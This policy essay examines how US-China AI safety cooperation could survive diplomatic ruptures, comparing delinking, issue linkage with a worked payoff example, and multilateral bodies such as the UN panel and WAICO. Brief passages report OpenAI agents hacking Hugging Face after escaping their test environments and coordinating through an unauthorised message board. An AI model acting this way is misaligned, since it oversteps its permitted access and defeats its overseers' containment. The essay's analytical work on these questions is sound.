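# Institutional designs for keeping AI safety cooperation alive when relations between rival states break down

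## AI safety cooperation between rival states and how it breaks

AI safety cooperation between rival states is work that governments, companies or scientists in competing countries do together to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The most important rivals are the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line for warning each other about serious incidents. Governments have often cut contacts of this kind when relations worsened, sometimes within days. Designers of such arrangements therefore ask how to build one that would still work in a crisis or even a war.

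### Why rivals might want it

The basic reason for rival states to cooperate on AI safety is that an accident in one can hurt the other. If a laboratory loses control of an AI system, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it, the system could reach computers in both countries over the internet.

More ordinary AI failures can also endanger people from another country. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, intelligence analysts at a US special operations command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship. Then a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis, and the command called off the operation. CNN first reported the story in September, citing four sources,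 and 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retold it. The Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter, so the account rests on CNN's sources. If they are right, officers who believed an unfounded chatbot report nearly endangered the crew of a Chinese ship, even though no AI had escaped human control.

In a second case, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to fight the attack, but that the models' safeguards had blocked the team. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

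Competition works against this cooperation because each government wants its own companies ahead, and a country that adopts a safety measure can lose its lead if its rival does not. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Bessent saw no contradiction with the talks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), because in his view an agreement to keep a human in charge of major military operations had nothing to do with competition. His position is coherent, but it leaves room only for cooperation that does not slow either side much.

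### Five tasks under one name

"Cooperation" covers at least five tasks, which differ a good deal in how much contact they need and how much each side gives away.

1. Sharing research. Scientists publish or exchange findings on how to make AI systems safer. They can do it through open journals without ever meeting. The difficulty is that a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon.
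2. Agreeing tests and standards. The two sides settle which abilities count as dangerous and how to measure them, so that a test result from Beijing means something in Washington. Bessent expected an exchange of this sort, on how to evaluate advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
3. Warning of incidents. One side tells the other promptly that something dangerous has happened. This needs little contact in ordinary months and a great deal of trust for a few hours, since a government has to admit a failure to a rival that might exploit it.
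4. Joint testing. Specialists from both countries examine the same model, or one country lets the other's specialists examine its own. Someone has to open up a system that companies and security agencies guard closely.
5. Mutual limits on development. Each side promises not to build or use certain systems, or to slow down, on condition that the other does the same. Each then needs some way to check.

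The heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Security Council for several of these in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding systems for governments to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. That is easier to promise than a mutual limit, because no foreign government has to verify it.

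Washington and Beijing have so far taken up only incident warnings and some exchange about testing methods, which are among the less demanding forms of cooperation. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Official US-China contact on AI, 2024 to 2026

Official talks about AI between the American and Chinese governments began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the meeting six months earlier. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology sector. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

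On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it didn't require either of them to report anything or admit inspectors.

The next step came almost two years later, under a different American president and as part of trade diplomacy. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held earlier AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. In New York, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

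Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published the result, and the Chinese government followed the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They match closely, and both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

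Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, but it is uncertain whether the dialogue held its own session there. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a dialogue session or the incident channel. On American television the next day, Bessent talked about what the two leaders had agreed but did not describe a meeting between specialists.

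He did announce an understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi had agreed, he said, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This covers more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much less solid. The Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general line about human control and no military commitment. Nine days later, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about the understanding in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how it would work.

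The leaders had not agreed on rules for the technology either. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi also warned the United States over Taiwan at the meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

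### Contact below the level of leaders

Every step in that sequence since September 2026 has followed the leaders' calendar. The New York talks came three days before a state visit, and the governments scheduled the next exchange for the month of a summit. Such an arrangement can move quickly while the two presidents are on good terms, but it has little to sustain it when they are not.

One of diplomats' two usual remedies is working-level contact, meaning regular contact between specialists or mid-level officials that does not wait for political leaders. For an incident line, it would mean named duty officers on each side who test the connection on a schedule and know each other's voices. The two governments took a step in this direction at the September summit, where they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In ABC News' *China and the US agree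 to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, interpreted the emphasis on working-level engagement as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". At that point, most of this work was still only planned.

The other remedy is Track II talks, held between non-officials such as scholars, scientists and retired diplomats. Senior Chinese and Western AI researchers have held such meetings since 2023. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can explore ideas that no serving official could safely raise, and then brief officials at home. Track II groups can also keep meeting while official talks are frozen, as long as their members can still travel and nobody punishes them for attending.

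### Four grades of rupture

A rupture is a breakdown in relations between states. Ruptures range from a cancelled meeting to a world war, and an arrangement that survives a cancelled meeting may not survive a war.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen talks | One or both governments stop meeting on some or all subjects, while embassies, trade and travel continue | China suspended climate and other talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan |
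| Sanctions and expulsions | Governments penalise each other's citizens, firms or institutions and send diplomats home | Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats in 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury |
| Limited war | Armed forces fight, but within bounds of place, aims or weapons | Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands for ten weeks in 1982, and neither attacked the other's mainland |
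| Great-power war | Leading military powers fight each other directly and on a large scale | The Second World War |

A grade describes a pair of states, so one conflict can produce several grades at once. Since February 2022 Russia and Ukraine have been at war, while Russia and the United States, which are not fighting each other, have been in the second grade. The boundaries between grades are also blurred. Washington has for years penalised particular Chinese technology companies without a general breakdown in relations, and it tightened the chip rules in the same week as the friendly meeting in Shenzhen. The United States and China have already fought one limited war, in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

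### How a rupture reaches cooperation

Cooperation breaks most directly through an order to suspend it. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany's research ministry and main science organisations froze cooperation with Russian state institutions. An order applies at once to every project in its scope, including those unrelated to the dispute. It is comparatively easy to reverse, because the people, money and equipment are still in place.

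Travel restrictions disrupt cooperation more slowly. In May 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that Washington linked to China's military. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such measures hurt joint testing most, since it may require people from both countries to work in the same room on the same machine.

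Sanctions make it unlawful to deal with a named person or institution. They also lead banks to refuse payments, and university lawyers to advise against contact, even when the law allows it. Partners often leave before a government imposes any sanctions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow that it had helped to found, the day after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began. The US government did not sanction Skoltech until that August.

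Cooperation can lose its funding even when the work itself isn't banned. Since 2011, the US Congress has barred NASA from spending its funds on bilateral projects with China unless it obtains special clearance. Cooperation that depends on one government's annual budget faces this risk even when relations are calm, because a handful of legislators can add such a clause and leave it there for years.

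When a state classifies research, it cuts off scientific exchange and can also alarm its rivals. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from American journals, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. States could also classify AI safety research when findings about controlling a model can be used to make it more capable.

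Accusations of disloyalty can discourage cooperation even when no law or order forbids it. In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China. They dropped the case a year later. A colleague who saw this happen could reasonably decide that a joint paper with a Chinese laboratory was not worth the risk. No later agreement between governments would oblige that colleague to reconsider, so the damage may well outlast the rupture that caused it.

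Physical destruction of communication links is a wartime risk. On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, a British ship cut the German telegraph cables that ran through the English Channel. A warning line between Washington and Beijing would also depend on cables or satellites, and the data centres at either end would be plausible targets.

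## Separating AI safety from other disputes

A rupture can end cooperation in several ways, and an order to suspend it is the only one that governments could simply agree not to use. Delinking is an agreement that cooperation on one issue will continue whatever happens on others. Under such an agreement, Washington and Beijing would keep exchanging warnings and test methods through a tariff fight, new chip controls or a confrontation over Taiwan. The opposite is issue linkage, in which a government makes its cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another.

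### The case for delinking

A model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten American hospitals and banks whether tariffs were high or low, and a quarrel over Taiwan would not make such an accident less likely. Tension probably increases the danger, because officers who already expect an attack are more likely to mistake a runaway program for one. A government that stops safety talks to punish its rival therefore also hurts itself, at a time when the danger is probably greater. It could replace the rival's soybeans with another country's, but it has no other source of early warning about an accident in the rival's laboratories.

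Safety talks can also serve a government's narrower interests. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials think the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, an American president who walked out would give up information about a competitor.

AI safety talks should also be kept separate from other disputes because leaders are tempted to suspend dialogues in protest. Doing so is visible and popular at home, and it stops no shipments and closes no factories. The leader can also ask for something later in return for restarting the dialogue. When China protested against the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including counter-narcotics and the return of illegal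 immigrants. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023.

According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that cooperation on drugs and repatriation had gone well and could go deeper on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The offer was friendly but conditional. If AI safety becomes another subject on which governments may suspend cooperation in protest, a government will probably do so eventually. Officials who expect that will put less effort into the work in the meantime.

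Delinking also has support in China. *Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (2026), an October editorial in the state-owned China Daily, argued that China and the United States must talk about safety even while they disagree on other important points. The editorial was responding to the US Treasury's announcement of a $200,000 fine against an American company for failing to report a $92,000 investment in a Shanghai robotics firm, the kind of dispute that delinking would set aside.

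A government angry enough to suspend AI safety talks over another dispute may also be angry enough to break a promise to keep the two separate. The promise still makes suspension a more serious step, because it turns an ordinary protest into a breach of an agreement. Whether that is enough to prevent a suspension depends on what each side would gain by breaking the promise and what it would lose.

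### The case for linkage

Three older works, none of them about AI, explain why negotiators often link issues on purpose. In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett consider agreements that would benefit the two sides overall but give most of the benefit to one. The other side refuses, and governments can rarely resolve this with a cash payment. Adding a second issue that mostly benefits the side that refused can solve the problem. If American companies would reveal more than they learned in an exchange of safety methods, Washington might still accept the exchange in a package with a trade concession, even though neither deal would succeed alone.

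Ernst Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980) distinguishes tactical linkage, in which negotiators tie unrelated issues together for leverage, from substantive linkage, which rests on a shared understanding that the issues are connected. Tactical links are fragile because either side can drop them once the bargaining advantage is gone. Trading AI warnings for soybean purchases would be tactical, while a deal covering both AI warnings and the security of the computers that run dangerous models would more plausibly be substantive.

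The strongest argument for linkage comes from the economics of cartels. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that companies that compete with each other in several markets can sometimes sustain an agreement in one market by threatening to retaliate in another. This works when the companies gain more from the agreement in the second market than is needed to keep them from breaking it, because the surplus can then support the first agreement. The same reasoning applies to states because they have no court that can reliably enforce their promises to each other.

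### A worked example

Suppose two governments cooperate on safety every year. Each values a benefit next year at 0.8 of the same benefit this year, at 0.64 the year after, and so on. Losing 1 in every future year is then equivalent to losing 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4 now. If one government cheats, it gains once, but the other notices and the cooperation ends for good. Cheating is worthwhile when that gain is larger than the present value of everything lost afterwards.

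| Arrangement | Single gain from cheating | Loss per period | Value of future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 5 | 1 | 4 | Fails |
| Trade alone | 5 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Safety and trade linked | 10 | 4 | 16 | Holds |
| Safety alone, with less to gain | 3 | 1 | 4 | Holds |

In the first row, safety cooperation fails on its own because each government can gain 5 by cheating and loses only 4. Trade holds on its own because a government that cheats gains 5 but loses 12. If the governments link the two, so that cheating on either ends both, a government that cheats does best to cheat on both at once. It would gain 10 and lose 16, so both agreements hold. This works because trade's surplus of 7 covers safety's shortfall of 1. If they instead linked safety to another agreement with the same figures as safety, a government that cheated on both would gain 10 and lose only 8,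 so both would fail.

The protection lasts only as long as trade does. If trade collapses for an unrelated reason, the 12 disappears, safety is back to 5 against 4, and safety cooperation collapses too.

Now suppose that a state gains only 3 by cheating on safety. Safety cooperation then holds on its own, because the state would lose 4. Linking it to trade would be unnecessary and would expose it to every trade quarrel. Delinking is the right choice here, though not in the first case, because it suits only self-enforcing cooperation, in which each side would lose more than it gained by cheating on that issue alone.

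How far the loss from cheating exceeds the gain also matters, because the example rests on two assumptions that a crisis could upset. One is that the governments value the next period at 0.8 of the current one. If they became less confident that their relationship would last, and this value fell to 0.7, a loss of 1 per period would be worth about 2.3. The delinked agreement would then fail, because cheating would still gain 3. An agreement linked to trade would survive, because cheating would gain 8 but lose about 9.3. Delinking thus protects safety cooperation from a collapse in trade but leaves it more exposed to a general loss of confidence in the relationship.

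The other assumption is that the rival detects cheating after one period. If detection takes two periods, the cheating state gains 3 in the first and 3 in the second, which is worth 2.4 in present terms, for a total of 5.4. Its losses start later and are worth only 3.2. Cheating now gains more than it loses, so a promise that looked self-enforcing with one-period detection no longer is.

Nobody has measured the real gain from cheating on an AI safety agreement, so it is unclear which row describes the United States and China. Even so, the figures show that designers should choose work that offers little gain from cheating and make cheating quick to detect.

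### Which technical subjects rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of technical work by four risks of sharing them. Sharing the work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, or help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could also expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of entry) in shared software.

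Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train the system. Protocols are written procedures, including company safety frameworks and shared definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do. The ratings were as follows.

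| Subject | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

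Protocols do best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification does nearly as well because the two sides can agree beforehand what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compared this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a rival who helps build the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

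Evaluations are harder to share because finding out the most a model can do requires techniques that may also improve the model. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a language model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some systems. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

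These ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues, none of whom was based at a Chinese institution. A panel from Beijing might worry more about foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. The ratings also leave out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This matters for delinking because a subject may be safe to share because little depends on it. In the worked example, cooperation requires both a small gain from cheating and a real loss when cooperation ends. Verification looks the more promising of the two safer subjects in this respect, because better checking would also help a state notice its rival's cheating sooner.

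RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, suggested that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether, which would rule out even work on verification, and to discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting instead. Its main reason was that much safety research can also be used for other purposes. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it follow American values or Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work inside has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

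RAND compared safety measures to seatbelts and brakes, which can let a driver go faster. It drew on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared basic information about them with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. It did not share them with Pakistan, partly because US policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it were more confident of its control over them. A country with more controllable AI might likewise put it into weapons sooner. This objection applies to any effective safety measure and is hard to answer in general. It is weakest against incident reporting, which both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues favour.

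By these ratings, Washington and Beijing have started with one easy subject and one harder one. The incident channel is the easy one, because it belongs with protocols. The exchange Bessent expected on testing models before release could be easy or hard, depending on what the two sides share. It would reveal little if they only described how their agencies organise tests, but a good deal if they shared the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

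### November 2026 as a test

The Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them.

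The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule (BIS 2026). Bessent's Treasury was thus restricting China's computing power while he sought China's cooperation on AI safety.

Beijing protested the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these reports, neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue. Two days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety, and Bessent kept the military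 AI understanding separate from competition, AsiaOne reported.

The outcome in Shenzhen cannot show whether AI safety was separate from the rest of the relationship. The two leaders discussed it despite a new dispute over AI chips, which is consistent with delinking having worked. But the worked example predicts the same result if safety was linked to trade, because trade was going well. The two governments had a tariff truce that ran until 10 January 2027 and a plan to cut tariffs on some $30 billion of goods, as Ng reported, with another summit to come. Either side would have put all of that at risk by walking out.

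There is some reason to suspect that the AI cooperation depended on the trade truce. The September talks on AI were part of the trade consultations, so a dispute that stopped the trade meetings could have stopped the AI talks too. The leaders also had to give up little on AI itself, since they discussed safety for only part of an hour's meeting and the military understanding has no way to check compliance. There would be better evidence that the cooperation can survive other disputes if officials kept answering the incident channel after the truce lapsed and tariffs rose again.

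Linkage can also work in the other direction, when a government holds back a security measure to preserve good relations. Trump suggested on 16 November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account the same day, describing an investigation that had begun in 2024. If Trump was right, American critics of the talks can fairly complain that officials weakened enforcement to avoid friction with China. Delinking should reassure those critics, because it would let Washington continue safety talks without softening chip controls.

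### China's objection

Chinese critics see that reassurance as the problem. A week before the summit, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting its words with its deeds by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The Chinese delegation made a similar complaint in Geneva in 2024.

The objection has force because chip controls are more closely tied to AI safety than most other disputes, such as those over Taiwan or soybeans. Chips determine how many powerful models China can train and run, and the safety talks are about those models. In Haas's terms, the link between the two subjects is substantive. Former US officials have also argued for the talks on the grounds that they offer a view of Beijing's vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that argument might wonder why China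 should supply that view to a government that is trying to slow it down.

Yet when the two ministries protested against the November rule, neither said that safety talks must wait until the controls are lifted. Both accused Washington of departing from what the two sides had agreed. That wording leaves Beijing free to make the talks depend on the controls later, which is useful for Beijing but creates uncertainty for anyone planning a permanent channel.

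Some Chinese specialists have proposed ways to separate AI safety from other disputes. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, Zhang Rui (2026) recommended "red lines" for competition and a list of subjects for cooperation. Military AI and advanced chip design would stay under strict control, and the list would include safety, basic science and technical standards. Zhang accepted that China and the United States will keep competing over chips, but wanted direct contact to continue even when they disagree seriously.

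Phoenix TV's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制* (2026) reported in September that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favoured taking each AI issue separately, on the basis of reciprocity. He thought the two countries were not ready for a single grand bargain. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said on the day of the New York talks that controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda, so the American side was already taking roughly this approach.

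Reciprocity is easy to arrange for incident warnings, since each side reports its own accidents and receives reports of the other's. It is harder for testing methods, because American laboratories have more to teach and so would give more away. If AI safety were kept fully separate from other disputes, Washington could not accept a trade concession to make up the difference, the remedy Tollison and Willett proposed. The two sides would have to balance the exchange within AI safety itself, perhaps by swapping American testing methods for China's experience with compulsory incident reporting, which RAND thought the United States could learn from.

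## Multilateral bodies and neutral host states

Even a fair exchange of safety work between Washington and Beijing would end if either government withdrew. A multilateral body, with many member states and a permanent office, might be harder to end, because a larger membership changes what a government gains by leaving. A neutral host is a state outside the rivalry that gives the cooperation a seat, legal protection and access for all parties, which changes where rivals can meet and under whose law. Governments often combine the two.

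### Why more members might help

The best reason to expect a multilateral body to outlast a bilateral deal is that boycotting the multilateral body mostly hurts the boycotter, so states have a reason to keep attending even without goodwill. If China suspended a bilateral dialogue to protest against an American arms sale to Taiwan, the United States would lose the dialogue too, which is the purpose of the protest. A multilateral meeting would go ahead without China, and American officials would attend it with one fewer rival present.

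The other reasons are more practical. A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, keeps the records and contact lists and books the next meeting even when ministers are not speaking. If many states pay into the budget, one legislature cannot end the work with a clause like the one that restricts NASA's projects with China. With a fixed calendar, neither government has to invite its rival or accept its rival's invitation. Third states also have reason to keep the body running, since a runaway model could harm them too.

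A government that leaves publicly should also lose some standing with the other members, though perhaps not much. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments and scientists assess climate research. The prospect of criticism evidently did not stop him. But the IPCC carried on without the United States, whereas a two-country climate dialogue would have ended.

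### Choices for a designer

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out the standard way to compare such bodies in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assume that states shape institutions to solve particular problems, and compare them on five features: who may join, which issues the body covers, how many tasks it centralises, who controls its decisions, and how flexible its terms are. Several of their conjectures about which features suit which problems bear on AI safety.

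- When members have strong reasons to cheat, a small membership works better, because it can shut out states that would take the benefits without contributing. When the difficulty is how to share the gains, a large membership helps, because it allows more trades.
- When states cannot see what the others are doing, they gain from a central office that collects and passes on information.
- States that contribute more to a body will have more control over it.
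- When nobody knows how a problem will develop, states prefer flexible terms, such as escape clauses, expiry dates and scheduled renegotiation.

These conjectures conflict when applied to AI safety. Mutual limits on development would invite cheating, which favours a small membership, while incident warnings would benefit from a central office that reaches many states. The technology changes fast enough to justify short agreements that are easy to leave, but these terms also make it easier for states to abandon a body in a crisis.

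The conjecture about control suggests that any body that gives its members equal votes would run into trouble. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Neither country has an obvious reason to let states with almost none of that computing power outvote it.

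Withdrawal terms are a part of flexibility that matters especially when relations break down. A notice period can preserve a membership if the dispute ends or the government changes before the period expires. In July 2020 Trump gave the required year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, but Biden took office in January 2021 and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time it was not cancelled before the year ended.

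### The UN panel and dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess existing research each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, open to every government, at which the panel presents its report. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military matters, so they cannot take up the promises about nuclear weapons and military AI that American and Chinese leaders made in Lima and Shenzhen.

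The United States joined the consensus in 2025 but objected when the General Assembly moved to appoint the experts. On 12 February 2026 it requested a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative asked the panel to focus on building AI skills and infrastructure in countries that lack them.

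The vote put two Americans on a panel that their government opposed. Lederer, in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, named them as the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. All 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the resolution allows no more than two of any nationality.

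Neither government can leave the panel, because states do not belong to it. Either could stay away from the dialogue, but the United States sent a White House adviser to the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues reported. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counted delegations from 163 countries. In September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States seems willing to take part in these forums as long as they make no decisions.

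A hostile government could do more damage by withholding money. The resolution provides no separate budget for the two bodies. The Secretary-General is to support them "within existing resources", supplemented by any voluntary contributions. The United States and China are together responsible for about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so if either stopped paying, the shortfall would affect the panel's small staff along with the rest of the organisation. The two bodies could also lapse. At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue them, and the dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

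In return for this weak footing, the panel has unusual freedom to publish. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, and its assessments take six or seven years, whereas the AI panel reports annually and can issue shorter briefs in between. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by a negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounted that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration, but richer countries refused any channel for government influence. It also warned that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers.

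One of those briefs came out in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Officials in Beijing could read about an American accident in a UN document that neither government had to approve. But the brief appeared about two months after the hack, too late to serve as a warning. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so it has no power to uncover an accident that a company or government keeps secret.

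### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it in Shanghai as an independent intergovernmental body, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. The United States did not sign.

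*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compared the proposed organization with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. It scored each out of 5, with one point apiece for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored 1, the UN panel and dialogue together scored 3, the network of government AI institutes also scored 3, and the European Union's AI Act scored 5. The comparison was made a month before the signing, which at least gave WAICO a list of founding members, but who will fund it and how it will vote matter more for its survival.

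WAICO's proposed rules would let any sovereign state join, without a test of political values. The United States could therefore join, but it has little reason to join a body that was founded by China, is based there, and puts development before safety. If China left, WAICO would lose its host, its sponsor and its strongest AI developer, and would probably collapse.

Without the United States as a member, WAICO cannot carry warnings between the two rivals. It could still keep Chinese specialists in touch with colleagues in Brazil or Indonesia after Western governments had cut their own ties with China, and those colleagues might also have Western contacts.

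Support for the UN continues in China alongside support for WAICO. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, called for a global safety system centred on the UN.

### The network of AI institutes

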